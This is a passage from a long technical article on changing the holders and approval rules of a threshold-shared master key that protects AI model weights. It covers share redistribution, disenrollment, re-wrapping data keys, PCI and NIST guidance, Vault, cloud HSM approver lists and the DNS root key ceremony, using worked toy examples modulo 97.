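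Holders under such a rule can redistribute the key again. One board member and staff 1 and 2 form a quorum, with multipliers 1, 2 and −1. To return to a 2-of-3 rule with new people, the board member might deal 10 + 6x, staff 1 might deal 31 + 5x, and staff 2 might deal 30 + 3x. The new shares are 55, 68 and 81, which lie on 42 + 13x.

Some rules need larger shares than others. Benaloh and Leichter prove that the rule "A and B, or B and C, or C and D" requires at least one share larger than the key. If every share were only as big as the key, A's share would have to determine C's, because otherwise A and C, who are not allowed to learn anything together, could compare their shares and rule out some keys. But then A could work out C's share and recover the key with D, which the rule forbids. In practice, someone has to hold two numbers. Writing the rule as "B and (A or C), or C and D" gives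 two to C and one to everybody else.

How much each holder must keep depends on the formula used to write the rule as well as on the rule itself. For example, a key might be available either to a board member with two of three security staff, or to all three staff. Followed literally, this formula gives each member of staff two numbers, one for each half. But the rule is the same as "any three of the four", which needs only one number each. An earlier general method by Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, which Benaloh and Leichter set out to improve, corresponds to writing every rule in one standard form, with "or" within groups and "and" between them. For a 6-of-11 rule it produces 462 pieces, and each holder keeps 252 of them, the same as the numbers of padlocks and keys in Shamir's cabinet.

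For large groups, most possible rules have no short formula, so Benaloh and Leichter's method would need impractically many or large shares for them. A rule that a board can state in a sentence is unlikely to be one of these. Software is more likely to limit a developer, because a library built only for thresholds will not perform even the easy toy calculations above.

### A promotion as extra numbers

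Formulas can also accommodate promotions. Suppose staff 1 becomes head of security and the company lets the head of security stand in for the board. In the formula, "board member" becomes "board member or head of security". During the redistribution, each old holder also sends staff 1 the board's subshare, 20 from holder 1 and 30 from holder 2. Staff 1 ends up with 10 and 31 instead of only 31.

The head of security now needs only one colleague, since 10 + 2·31 − 30 = 42. Two people can therefore do what used to take three, which the company may not have wanted. If the board wants three people every time, it has to write a formula that requires them, for example one that calls for any two of the other staff whenever the head of security acts for the board.

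Under a plain threshold, promoting a holder means giving them a second share, at another position on the curve, as Shamir proposed for company presidents. In the 3-of-4 example, the old holders could promote new holder 2 by also sending the heights of their curves at x = 5, which are 92 and 59. Holder 2 combines them into a second share, 2·92 − 59 = 125, or 28 modulo 97. Using both of their own shares, 66 and 28, and holder 3's share, 5, holder 2 can then compute the key as 5·66 − 5·5 + 28 = 333, or 42 modulo 97.

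In their general proof, Desmedt and Jajodia treat every share as a list of this kind. An old holder with two numbers shares each separately. The subshares for one new holder form a grid, with a row for each number in the old share and a column for each number in the new one. The new holder combines the rows using the old weights. In Benaloh and Leichter's schemes, many of those weights are zero or one, because a quorum that needs only one of a holder's numbers ignores the rest.

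Promotions only add quorums, so they don't need the cooperation of anyone who loses by them. A demotion must make an existing share useless, which the old holders can do only by redistributing new shares to everyone and erasing their old ones.

### RSA shares grow and discrete-log shares do not

How often a company can redistribute depends on the type of master key. Systems that use ElGamal, whose security rests on the difficulty of discrete logarithms, work like the toy example with a much larger prime. Every holder knows the prime and can reduce results modulo it, so the shares don't grow with repeated redistribution. The new shares 46, 66, 5 and 57 are below 97, as the old ones were, and shares would still be below 97 after a thousand redistributions. The shares of an ordinary symmetric key that a quorum assembles also stay below the prime, if the holders share the key modulo a known prime.

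RSA, the other common kind of key pair, lacks this convenience. People holding shares of an RSA private key would need to reduce their results modulo a number that only the key's creator knows, and anyone who learned that number could work out the private key. The original dealer can use the number to create the first shares, but the holders can't use it when they later redistribute the key.

In Desmedt and Jajodia's solution, the holders share their values as ordinary whole numbers, without taking remainders. No such scheme can be perfectly secret. For example, if a holder hides a number k between 0 and 96 by adding a random number r between 0 and 999,999, a total of 3 would prove that k is at most 3. Totals that reveal anything about k come up less than once in 10,000 tries, and choosing r from a larger range makes them rarer. This is close enough to perfect secrecy for practical purposes,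 but hiding a two-digit number now takes a six- or seven-digit number.

The new share is as long as the disguise. The next redistribution has to hide that longer share, which takes an even longer disguise. How fast shares grow depends on the approval rule and the safety margin. If each round merely doubled the length, 3,072-bit shares would grow to 98,304 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, after five rounds. A company that redistributed every quarter for five years would have shares of about 400 megabytes. Desmedt and Jajodia call this a memory effect and leave open whether it can be avoided for RSA. With their protocol, a developer that expects frequent staff changes has a good reason to choose a discrete-log master key.

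### Preparing the change when the key is first shared

Redistribution needs private channels between the old and new holders on the day of the change, and these may not exist. Barwick, Jackson and Martin (2005), in *Updating the Parameters of a Threshold Scheme by Minimal Broadcast*, point out that people often hand over the shares of a root key in person, which is hard to repeat if the holders work in different countries. The dealer can instead give the holders extra material at the start, and later change the rule with a public announcement.

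The crudest announcement a dealer can make is the share of someone who has left. If the dealer publishes holder 3's share, 63, the threshold and the number of holders both fall by one, so the 2-of-3 rule becomes a 1-of-2 rule. Holder 1 can then recover the key alone, as (3·49 − 63)/2 = 42, and so can holder 2.

To remove a holder and keep the threshold, the key has to change. *Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment* (Blakley, Blakley and colleagues, 1993) works out what this requires when the dealer can use only a public channel. One of its constructions, credited to Ernest Brickell and Douglas Stinson, gives each holder a share and a set of random numbers called pads, one for each departure the scheme should handle. Suppose holder 1 has the pad 20 and holder 2 has the pad 60. When holder 3 leaves, the dealer picks a new key, 15, and the line 15 + 30x, which gives holders 1 and 2 the new shares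 45 and 75. The dealer adds each holder's pad to their new share, modulo 97, and publicly announces the results, 65 and 38. Holder 1 subtracts 20 from 65 and gets 45. Holder 2 subtracts 60 from 38 and gets −22, which is 75 modulo 97. Holder 3 hears both announcements but learns nothing from them, because without the pads, either number could correspond to any share.

Blakley and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind needs shares at least L + 1 times as long as the key if it is to survive L departures. A group one holder short of a quorum knows nothing about any of the L + 1 keys that the dealer will use in turn. When one more holder joins, the group can use the announcements to work out all of them. Because the keys are independent, the last holder's share must have supplied L + 1 keys' worth of information. For a 256-bit master key and ten departures, the minimum is 352 bytes for each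 holder.

Storage is therefore not a problem for a developer with a short master key. But the dealer has to know each new key, and so becomes the single keeper that secret sharing was supposed to replace. The data key also needs re-wrapping every time, because the old master key is gone.

The key has to change here. Martin states that, in schemes whose secrecy does not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power, the secret must change if any group that could recover it under the old arrangement should not be able to under the new one. Under the old 2-of-3 rule, holders 1 and 3 could compute 42, and nothing can force them to destroy the shares they have written down. Redistribution keeps the key at 42, so it relies on the holders to erase their old shares.

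Another of the constructions uses spare shares and much shorter announcements. At set-up, the dealer shares the present key under the present threshold, a second key under a threshold one higher, a third under a threshold two higher, and so on. In the toy example, the second key might be 15, shared under a 3-of-3 rule on the curve 15 + 4x + 6x², which gives holders 1, 2 and 3 the spare shares 25, 47 and 81. When holder 3 leaves, the dealer announces 81. Holders 1 and 2 combine it with their own spares to recover the second key, 3·25 − 3·47 + 81 = 15. Neither can do this alone, so the threshold is still two.

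Li and Poovendran (2003), in *Broadcast Enforced Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment*, found that the definition behind these schemes lets a coalition of holders reconstruct all the keys without any announcement from the dealer, who then has no control over the removal of holders. In the toy version, holders 1, 2 and 3 can pool 25, 47 and 81 on the first day and learn the key meant for use after holder 3 leaves. The pads avoid this problem because they are unrelated to the next key until the dealer makes an announcement. Li and Poovendran add a constraint to the definition that delays the dealer's loss of control.

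Dealers could also give each holder one share for every rule that the company might ever adopt, so that an announcement would only need to name the new rule. Barwick and colleagues call this impractical, and Martin describes the result as "potentially enormous shares". Covering every possible threshold in every possible subgroup takes 48 shares per holder with five holders, and about 5.5 million per holder with twenty.

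If the dealer gives out the smallest possible shares instead, Barwick and colleagues find that the announcement must grow. They were surprised that its minimum size hardly depends on how many changes the dealer has allowed for. Under their bounds, as summarized by Martin, changing a 3-of-5 rule to a 3-of-4 rule requires shares twice as long as the key. The announcement must contain at least two key-sized numbers if the dealer has prepared for any number of departures at the same threshold, and at least one if the dealer knew that exactly one person would leave. Lowering the threshold alone takes no extra storage, because the dealer can publish one more point on the curve.

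An announcement alone cannot add a new holder, because a newcomer has no secret with which to decode it. Barwick and colleagues give three ways around this. The dealer can set up a private channel to the newcomer, existing holders can pass on what the newcomer needs, or the dealer can issue a key at the start to everyone who might one day become a holder, whom they call "sleeping participants". Only the first two are realistic for a company that cannot know in advance whom it will hire, and both require the private channels that the preparation was meant to avoid.

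Raising the threshold is the only change that holders can prepare for and then make alone. *Changing thresholds in the absence of secure channels* (Martin, Pieprzyk and colleagues) studies schemes that let them do this without the dealer's help. Each holder applies a publicly known calculation to their share and keeps only the result. *Threshold changeable secret sharing schemes revisited* (Zhang, Chee and colleagues, 2012) gives a version based on Shamir's scheme. For example, let the key be the pair of numbers 42 and 8. The dealer uses the line 42 + 7x and the curve 42 + 8x + 3x², and gives each holder the heights of both at that holder's own value of x.

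| Holder | Height of the line | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 53 |
| 2 | 56 | 70 |
| 3 | 63 | 93 |

At first, any two holders can recover the key. Holders 1 and 2 find the line from 49 and 56. The dealer has chosen the curve so that its difference from the line, divided by x, is another straight line. Holder 1's difference is 4 and holder 2's is 14, so the divided values are 4/1 = 4 and 14/2 = 7. These determine the line 1 + 3x, so the holders know the whole curve and can read off 42 and 8. To raise the threshold to three, each holder deletes the first number, the height on the line, so that three heights on the curve are needed to determine it.

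The shares are the same length as the key, the minimum for any perfect scheme, and half as long after the change. But Zhang and colleagues find two faults in this and similar designs. After the change, two holders still learn something about the key, because 53 and 70 reduce the possible pairs from 9,409 to 97. Worse, any two holders who secretly keep their first numbers can still use the key.

To repair this, Zhang and colleagues bring the dealer back. In their improved scheme, nobody can recover the key until the dealer announces a message that activates one of the thresholds chosen at the start. Fewer holders than that threshold cannot recover the key, even if they have kept everything they received. The dealer can activate only one threshold, and any later increase requires a new secret. This might suit a backup key that stays locked until an emergency, but a master key that a quorum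 uses every week would already have had its threshold activated by the time the rule needed to change.

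## Making a new key and re-wrapping the data key

Redistribution keeps the master key at 42, so its security depends on old holders erasing their shares. A developer can instead retire 42 and have the new holders make a new master key. A quorum of old holders unwraps the data key one last time, and someone wraps it under the new master key. The company then destroys every copy of the old wrapped key. The data key doesn't change, so the weight files stay as they are.

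### The case for retiring the old key

The best argument for replacing the key is that it still helps when a full quorum leaves together. If holders 2 and 3 resign on the same day, they can combine their shares, 56 and 63, to recover the key, 42, and no refresh or redistribution can change that. After a replacement, 42 opens only the old wrapped copies of the data key. The company still has to destroy those copies, and replacement fails if the pair took one with them. But the copies should be on the company's own servers and backups, while old shares could be on a former employee's laptop.

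Old and new holders also need much less contact with each other than in a redistribution, where each acting old holder must send every new holder a private message. If the master key is a key pair, the old holders need only the new public key, which isn't secret. The new holders exchange private messages only among themselves, and can do so weeks before the hand-over.

The new key also doesn't have to be the same kind as the old one. Redistribution works only between linear schemes, and each round makes RSA shares longer. A new RSA key has short shares again, and a company could switch to ElGamal or a new approval rule at the same time.

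The drawback of making a new master key is that the public half changes, so every system that wraps data keys needs the new one. The old quorum must also re-wrap every data key that the old master key protects. A developer with a separate data key for each model version could permanently lose a version by overlooking its data key and then destroying the old master key.

### The hand-over step by step

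Shares in the toy example still use arithmetic modulo 97, while wrapped keys, like the commitments, use powers of 16 modulo 389. The old master key's private half is 42 and its public half is 16⁴² = 25. The data key is 13. To wrap it, the company chose a random number, 5, and stored the pair 16⁵ = 221 and 13·25⁵ = 252.

1. Three new holders make a master key. Each picks a random line and sends the others its heights, as in a refresh, except that the lines need not pass through zero. If they pick 50 + 3x, 71 + 5x and 64 + 4x, the lines add up to 88 + 12x, and the new shares are 3, 15 and 27. The new private half is 88, which nobody knows, because each holder knows only one of the three numbers that make it up. The holders publish 16⁵⁰, 16⁷¹ and 16⁶⁴, which are 325, 69 and 55. Their product, 245, is the new public half.
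2. Old holders 1 and 2 unwrap the data key. Holder 1 computes 221⁴⁹ = 143 and holder 2 computes 221⁵⁶ = 121. A third machine computes 143²/121 = 169, then divides 252 by 169 to get 13.
3. The third machine wraps 13 for the new holders. It chooses a random number, 10, and stores the pair 16¹⁰ = 216 and 13·245¹⁰ = 278.
4. The new holders check that they can unwrap the new pair, and the company deletes the old one.

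Anyone who later works out 42 and tries it on the new pair gets 348 instead of 13.

The data key is exposed in steps 2 and 3, when the third machine has 13 in readable form. If the old holders had assembled their master key there, the machine would also have had 42, and a thief with access to it could have unwrapped every data key under that master key. Threshold decryption limits the theft to the data keys that the holders unwrap in that session. But one data key may be enough for a thief, because 13 still opens the weight files after the re-wrapping.

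With ElGamal, the old holders can avoid even this exposure by removing the old wrapping and adding the new one in a single calculation. Holder 1 picks a random number, 4, and sends 245⁴/143² = 94 and 16⁴ = 184. Holder 2 picks 6 and sends 245⁶·121 = 164 and 16⁶ = 35. Anyone can then multiply the stored 252 by 94 and 164 to get 278, and multiply 184 by 35 to get 216. This is the same pair as in step 3, because 4 and 6 add to 10, but no machine has computed 13. With real key sizes, holder 2 can't remove 245⁴ from holder 1's number without knowing the 4 or the new private half.

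This is a modest gain for model weights. The hand-over doesn't expose the data key to another machine, but any machine that loads the weights still receives the key in readable form. The method needs ElGamal's algebra, so a company that wraps its data keys with AES has to unwrap them on some machine, use heavier joint computation, or leave the job to tamper-resistant hardware.

### What the payment-card and government rules ask for

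The clearest rule in favour of replacement comes from the payment-card industry. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers businesses that store card data. Under requirement 3.7.5, they must have procedures for "the retirement, replacement, or destruction of keys" on three occasions:

- "The key has reached the end of its defined cryptoperiod", meaning the time for which its owner allows its use.
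- The key's integrity has weakened. This includes the case "when personnel with knowledge of a cleartext key component leaves the company", and the case when they leave "the role for which the key component was known".
- Somebody knows or suspects that an attacker has the key. The standard's words are "suspected of or known to be compromised".

This wording is from version 4.0.1 (June 2024). Young (2024), in *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements*, gives 31 December 2024 as the previous version's retirement date.

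The second occasion covers promotions as well as resignations, since a holder who moves to another post has left the role. But the phrase "as deemed necessary" leaves room for judgement, and the word "cleartext" narrows the requirement. A holder whose share never leaves a smart card has used a key component without knowing its value, so that person's departure would not obviously count. The requirement doesn't mention giving the remaining holders new shares of the same key. A company that did this could argue that the leaver's share no longer weakens the key, though an assessor might not agree. The requirement doesn't bind an AI developer protecting weights, but it is a precedent for replacing a key when one holder leaves, even if that person's share reveals nothing about the key on its own.

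The PCI Security Standards Council advises that, under a 2-of-3 rule, someone who once held component A should never receive B or C, because they may remember A. The same advice applies to any shared key. If a company keeps the same key and shares for years, more and more of its staff will be unsuitable to hold the other shares. The council also rejects simply cutting a key in two. Someone with half of a 128-bit key would have only 64 bits left to guess, whereas a single Shamir share would not make the key easier to guess.

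Another requirement, to prevent unauthorised substitution of keys, matters especially in step 3. If an intruder replaces 245 with their own public half, the old quorum will wrap the data key for the intruder. The new public half need not be secret, but the old holders must be sure whose it is. They could check it with the new holders in person or by telephone.

Government guidance gives weaker support for replacing a key when someone leaves. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (revision 5, May 2020) lists fourteen factors that affect how long a key should stay in use. They include the number and location of copies of the key, and "Personnel turnover (e.g., of system administrators and CA system personnel)", where a CA, or certificate authority, is an organisation that vouches for public keys. High turnover is therefore a reason to choose a shorter life for the key, but the list doesn't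 require replacing it every time someone resigns.

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft of the sixth revision, gives three reasons for changing a key: "The key may have been compromised", "The key's cryptoperiod may be nearing expiration", and a wish to limit "the amount of data protected with any given key". The third hardly applies to a master key that wraps a few 32-byte data keys. A departure isn't on the list, so it would have to count as a possible compromise. This seems right when two hostile holders leave under a 2-of-3 rule, but doubtful when one leaves on good terms.

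The draft also requires an organisation to de-register anyone who leaves, so that others stop relying on that person's keys. De-registration ends the person's authorisation but doesn't erase any key material they have copied.

Barker and Barker distinguish re-keying, which makes a new key independent of the old one, from key update, in which the new key is derived from the old. They forbid key update in US federal applications. The company's new master key has to be random because, if the company made it by doubling the old one, holders 2 and 3 could work out the old key, 42, double it, and open the new wrapped key as well.

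NIST says that short key lifetimes generally improve security, but that where people distribute keys by hand, error and "frailty" may make frequent changes riskier than rare ones, so "fewer, well-controlled manual key distributions" can be better. This warning applies to a company that flies its holders to a secure room for each change, and equally to redistribution if the company delivers those shares by hand. A NIST footnote slightly favors refreshing the shares instead. Deleting a key may not fully remove it, and keys kept in memory for a long time can become "burned in", but splitting the key into frequently updated shares can reduce the problem.

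### Vault's two operations

HashiCorp's Vault, the secrets store described earlier, has one operation for changing the key holders, called rekeying, and another for changing the key that encrypts its data, called rotating. Vault's root key corresponds to the master key, and its encryption key corresponds to the data key.

| | Rekey | Rotate |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | A quorum of the current holders | Anyone with the right permission in Vault |
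| What Vault replaces | The root key and all its shares | The encryption key |
| What Vault re-encrypts | The encryption key | None of the data already in storage |
| What stays in use | The encryption key | The root key, its shares and, for old data, the old encryption key |

Rekeying is a simpler form of the step-by-step hand-over. The operators choose the number of shares and the threshold for the new root key, then supply old shares until they reach the old threshold. Vault then generates the new root key and splits it. HashiCorp's pages differ on whether the shares rebuild the root key or another key that protects it, but either way the holders get new shares and the old ones stop working. HashiCorp requires a quorum so that a single malicious operator can't invalidate the root key.

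Unlike the three new holders in the toy example, the Vault server has access to the whole new key. It also returns all the new shares to the operator who ran the command, who could read them and meet the quorum alone. Vault can prevent this by encrypting each share with its intended holder's PGP key. HashiCorp's *rekeying and rotating* also describes an option to check that the new shares work before the root key changes, which serves the same purpose as step 4.

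Rotating adds a new encryption key to Vault's key ring. Vault uses the new key for everything it writes from then on and keeps the old ones to read older entries. Since version 1.7, Vault has also rotated automatically before a key reaches 2³² (about 4.3 billion) encryptions, the limit HashiCorp takes from NIST's guidance for this use of AES.

Neither operation can replace the other. If a holder resigns and the company only rotates, that person's share still works, and a quorum that includes it can reach both the old and the new encryption keys. If the company only rekeys, a former administrator who copied the encryption key can still read any stored data they obtain. The names make the two easy to confuse. OpenBao's *Key Rotate*, documentation for an open-source project that began as a copy of Vault, explains that its developers dropped "rekey" because the two terms were ambiguous. OpenBao's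 commands now begin with "rotate" and name the key being rotated.

Vault's rotation method also suits a database better than a model. A database gradually moves to the new key as its users overwrite old entries. Nobody overwrites the weights of a finished model, so they would stay under the old data key until the developer re-encrypted them.

### How much work re-encryption takes

Re-wrapping is attractive partly because re-encryption is thought to take a lot of work. In *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data*, Subbiah and Blough (2005) wrote that decrypting and re-encrypting all stored data "may not be practical" and gave this as a reason to avoid encryption for long-lived data, but they didn't measure how long the work would take.

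Re-encrypting a single copy of a model does not take long. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 TB, which is 62.5 billion times the size of a 32-byte data key. If we assume a speed of 5 GB/s, which is plausible for a server processor with built-in AES instructions, encrypting them takes less than seven minutes. At a tenth of that speed, it takes 67 minutes. Decrypting the old files first could double the time if the machine does one task after the other. Moving 2 TB over a ten-gigabit network connection takes about 27 minutes, so the network or the disks may be slower than the encryption.

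Most of the cost comes from the number of copies. NIST describes the cost of changing keys as "painfully high" in some cases, such as very large databases, databases spread over many places, and keys with very many scattered holders. A widely used model also exists in many places, which may include several data centres, backups, and machines that are answering users' requests. Overwriting the files underneath a running service risks a failure when that service next loads them. It is safer to write a second encrypted copy beside the first, give each service access to the new data key, move the services over one by one, and then delete the old files. With forty copies, this temporarily takes another 80 TB of storage. Someone also has to find the offline backups, because anyone who has the old data key and can reach a forgotten backup can still read it.

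Re-wrapping therefore mainly saves coordination, and it saves much less computing than the file sizes suggest. A routine resignation doesn't justify moving every service to new files. But if a developer suspects that someone has copied the data key, the model's size isn't a good reason to leave the files as they are.

Subbiah and Blough's own solution was to store the data itself as shares on several servers, without encryption. Refreshing a separate secret for each file would take enormous traffic, so the servers refresh just one system secret and add its new shares to the shares of every file. This adds a known multiple of the system secret to each file, which the servers cancel out when somebody reads the file. The servers exchange far fewer messages this way, but each one still has to update every number it stores, and with Shamir's scheme each share is as long as the data. Three servers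 would need 6 TB for a 2 TB model and would have to rewrite all of it at each refresh, which is more work than re-encrypting one copy.

### Changing the key without decrypting the files

Updatable encryption lets a storage server move encrypted files to a new data key without reading them. The owner sends the server a short token calculated from the old and new keys, and the server uses it to convert the files. In a toy version modulo 97, suppose the old data key is 13 and the new one is 60. Each block of the file has its own public number, and the owner encrypts the block by adding the key times that number. A block of 20 with the public number 5 becomes 20 + 13·5 = 85. The token is 60 − 13 = 47, so the server adds 47·5 to 85 and gets 29, the same result as encrypting the block with the new key (20 + 60·5). Real schemes replace the multiplication with a function that hides the key but still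 allows this conversion. A developer could send the same token to every site that has a copy, without any of them needing to see the weights during the change. The server still has to process every byte, and these additive schemes are usually much slower than AES. Anyone who has both the old key and the token can add them to get the new key, so the token must not reach a departed employee. For weights that many machines already decrypt every day, ordinary re-encryption on one of those machines is probably simpler.

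"Silent" threshold encryption makes it possible to change who can unwrap a key without step 1 of the hand-over. *Threshold Encryption with Silent Setup*, by Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, describes a scheme in which each person makes a key pair alone. A fixed public calculation then combines the public keys of any chosen group into one joint key, and the members don't need to exchange messages. The threshold can also vary. Every employee who might become a holder could publish a public key on joining the company. When the board chose a new group, a quorum of the old group would unwrap the data key and wrap it for the new group under the new threshold, and nobody would need to hand out shares. People who had left would keep their private keys, and a quorum of them could still unwrap any surviving copy of the data key that was wrapped for the old group.

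He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Silent Threshold Signatures and Silent Threshold Encryption for Dynamic Committees*, adapted the idea to small committees that change often within a large population. They describe their encryption scheme as the first of its kind, but report measurements only for the matching signature scheme. With about a million registered parties and a committee of 1,024, each party needs 97.5 seconds of one-time preparation. Combining a committee's signatures takes 0.145 seconds, about 143 times as fast as the earlier scheme they compare it with. They first reported a factor of 1,907, before they improved the older scheme's code and corrected their own.

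The same revision fixed a security flaw that let a dishonest participant register a key built from other people's keys so that theirs cancelled out. In a simplified scheme that multiplies public keys together, if an honest holder publishes 16⁵⁰, an attacker can publish 16⁷ divided by 16⁵⁰. The product is 16⁷, and the attacker knows its private key, 7. The revised version requires everyone who registers to prove that they know the private key behind their public one. According to the revised paper, the new guarantees don't apply to the original construction.

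A company with five holders can generate a shared key in the ordinary way with a few messages, so it gains little from a silent-setup system built for a million. The main benefit is that the new holders don't all have to be online at the same time. That convenience is hardly worth trusting the company's most valuable files to a scheme that its designers have already had to repair once.

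## Keeping the key in hardware and changing who may approve its use

Redistribution and re-wrapping apply when people hold pieces of a key. A developer can instead generate the master key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that wraps and unwraps data keys itself and never releases the master key in readable form. Staff hold only credentials, such as a smart card or a private key on a USB token, which the device checks before it uses the master key. When somebody leaves, the company removes their credential from the list the device accepts.

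The main advantage over secret sharing is that a credential carries no information about the master key. If holders 2 and 3 in the toy example had tokens instead of shares, they could leave together and keep the tokens forever, but they still couldn't calculate 42. A staff change also leaves the master key, the wrapped data key and everyone else's credentials unchanged.

### Editing a list of approvers

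Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM, launched in February 2026, gives each customer its own section of an HSM, called an instance. In *Introducing Single-tenant Cloud HSM to support more data encryption control*, Bapat and Rad (2026) present Google's case for it, saying that the customer controls the root key, that no single person can make sensitive changes, and that the customer can withdraw Google's access at any time, which makes every key in the instance unusable.

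Each approver has an RSA key pair, ideally on a physical token, and the customer registers the public keys. There must be at least three approvers, and the number required to agree to a change must be at least two and lower than the total. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* gives the steps for replacing an approver, for example when a company with a 2-of-3 rule wants to replace approver 3 with approver 4.

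1. Approver 4 generates a key pair, and someone with permission to make proposals proposes adding the public half.
2. The service issues challenges, which are short messages to sign. Two existing approvers sign theirs, and approver 4 signs one with the new key.
3. The approvers upload the signatures, and someone with a separate permission carries out the proposal, no more than 24 hours after its creation. The change takes 15 to 30 minutes.
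4. A new proposal removes approver 3's public key. Two of the others sign, and approver 3's private key can no longer approve anything.

The company can replace approver 3 without their help or the return of their token. Only one proposal can be active at once, so the company adds the new approver first, which briefly creates a 2-of-4 rule. Removing approver 3 first would briefly leave two approvers and no spare.

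If approvers 2 and 3 leave together, they know nothing about the master key, but approver 1 cannot remove them or add anyone else. Google also disables the instance unless a quorum approves a refresh at least every 120 days. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* warns that Google can't restore access if a quorum of approval keys is lost, and recommends registering at least one spare. The spare needs its own keeper, because an approver who could also reach it could satisfy a 2-of-3 rule alone.

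The product has two limits that matter for model weights. First, the customer can never change the number of approvals, so a company that grows from three approvers to nine still needs only two of them. To require five, it would have to create a new instance and re-wrap its data keys under a new master key there. Second, the quorum covers only the administration of the instance. Google's ordinary cloud permissions control which people and programs can use an existing key, so one employee with permission to decrypt could unwrap a data key alone. When someone leaves, the company also has to withdraw that permission.

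An AWS approval team can change its approvers, its threshold, or both. According to AWS's *Update an approval team*, an administrator drafts the change, and the current team has 24 hours to approve it under the existing rule. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-4, for example, requires two of the three current approvers to agree. The new approver then has another 24 hours to accept, while the old team continues to operate. If any new approver declines or doesn't answer, the whole update fails. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* says that not responding counts as a rejection, so approvers who have stopped reading their email can block a change unintentionally.

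To catch this early, AWS added test approvals and recommends running one every 90 days (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). But approval teams apply only to a fixed list of operations, such as sharing a locked backup vault with another account, so a developer couldn't simply put a team in charge of every use of a master key.

### Trusting the people who run the list, and the maker

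An approval rule depends on the system that identifies the approvers. AWS (2026) now emails approvers a six-digit code before it accepts their votes, to stop administrators of its login service from resetting an approver's credentials and voting in that person's name. An administrator who could also read the approver's email might still be able to do this. Google's approvers sign with private keys that a login administrator doesn't have, so resetting a password would not be enough to forge a signature. Problems with the login service can also block votes. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, if a company deletes the directory of users behind its approval teams, no team member can vote until the company repairs the connection.

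The company must also trust the HSM's manufacturer. An HSM contains the whole key, so one serious flaw in its firmware could expose the key, however carefully the company maintains its list of approvers. With threshold decryption, a thief has to break into a quorum of machines, which could come from different manufacturers. Google's service uses HSMs made by Marvell, and Bapat and Rad point to their validation under FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard. Validation is evidence that the HSMs were tested against that standard, but the testers could have missed a flaw.

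### The backup brings the shares back

HSMs break and wear out, and some destroy their keys when they detect tampering, so a key kept in only one device could be lost. Makers therefore provide an encrypted backup, and Entrust and Microsoft both use secret sharing to protect the key to that backup.

Entrust's nShield HSMs work in groups that share one "Security World key", which encrypts the group's other data on ordinary disks. Entrust's *Robustness* explains that the HSMs automatically create an encrypted recovery copy of this key. The means to decrypt the copy are split across a set of N administrator cards, and any K of them are enough. Staff need these cards only for recovery, replacing card sets and adding HSMs. If a card is lost or fails, Entrust tells customers to replace the whole set immediately. A company could also replace the set when a cardholder leaves. Entrust's *Replace the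 ACS* describes the procedure.

1. A quorum of current cardholders insert their cards and enter their passphrases. The company must also have enough blank cards for a complete new set.
2. The HSM loads the secret that protects the recovery copy.
3. It creates a new secret, divides it among the new cards, and makes a new recovery copy protected by that secret.
4. Staff copy the updated file to every other machine in the group, back it up, and test the new cards. A machine that misses the update could lose administrative access.
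5. Staff erase the old cards.

This is re-wrapping applied to the HSM's own backup, and it has the same weakness. Entrust warns that an attacker with the old card set and the old data, perhaps from a backup tape, could re-create all the keys. Because the Security World key hasn't changed, the old cards and a current backup would also expose keys created after the replacement. The remaining holders have to erase their old cards, as they would old shares, but here a witness can at least watch them do it.

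Entrust's command-line tool for replacing administrator cards, racs, keeps the old values of K and N. But according to Entrust's *Replace OCS and softcards*, a quorum of administrator cards can authorise a new set of operator cards, which protect particular keys in daily use, with a different threshold. If only one person leaves, an administrator can act more quickly by removing that person's card from the list of permitted serial numbers described in Entrust's *Configuring Allowed Smart Cards for an nShield HSM*.

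Companies can switch off recovery for especially important keys, but only when they create them. Entrust says nobody can add recovery data to a key later, or remove it securely. Switching off recovery is realistic for a master key, because the developer needs to back up only the data key. It could wrap the data key separately under master keys in two unconnected HSMs, and use either copy if the other device failed. After a departure, it would have to edit both approver lists.

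Microsoft's Managed HSM has a backup file called the security domain. *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* explains that customers supply at least three RSA public keys, and the HSM uses Shamir's scheme to encrypt the file so that a chosen number of the matching private keys can open it. Customers should review the arrangement every quarter and whenever a member of the quorum leaves. According to Microsoft, re-creating the HSM elsewhere requires the file, a quorum of the private keys, and a full backup. Former holders who together had kept all of these would also have the master key, even after being removed from the list of users.

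If an attacker obtains the security domain, Microsoft tells the customer to decrypt everything, set up a new HSM with a new domain, and start again, because key material can't move between HSMs with different domains. Microsoft treats a lost domain the same way, so careless record-keeping after a resignation could force a developer to re-encrypt its weights.

### Twenty-one volunteers and the DNS root key

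The internet's root signing key shows how this works over many years of turnover. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. The root key, called the key signing key (KSK), is at the top of this chain of signatures. IANA, the part of the internet body ICANN that manages the key, keeps it in HSMs in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The HSMs are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. About four times a year, IANA holds a ceremony at which the KSK signs the working keys for the next three months. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the ceremony's volunteers, says that outside witnesses help maintain public trust.

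Kim Davies, the head of IANA, described the roles in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). Fourteen volunteers are cryptographic officers, seven for each site, and any three of a site's seven can activate its HSMs. Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, do not attend routine ceremonies. They hold shares of the key to an encrypted backup, which is kept at the two sites. Neither ICANN nor the share holders can restore the KSK without the other.

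An officer who leaves has little to take with them. According to a 2010 post on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, an officer's physical key opens a deposit box at the site. The box contains a smart card that never leaves the building and only authenticates its user to the HSM. Share holders, by contrast, each keep a card containing part of a key, usually in a bank's safe deposit box.

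Only four of the 21 people who became officers or share holders in 2010 still serve. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists nineteen departures, because two places changed hands twice, and twelve people in reserve. It bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, so staff resignations at IANA don't remove any officers or share holders.

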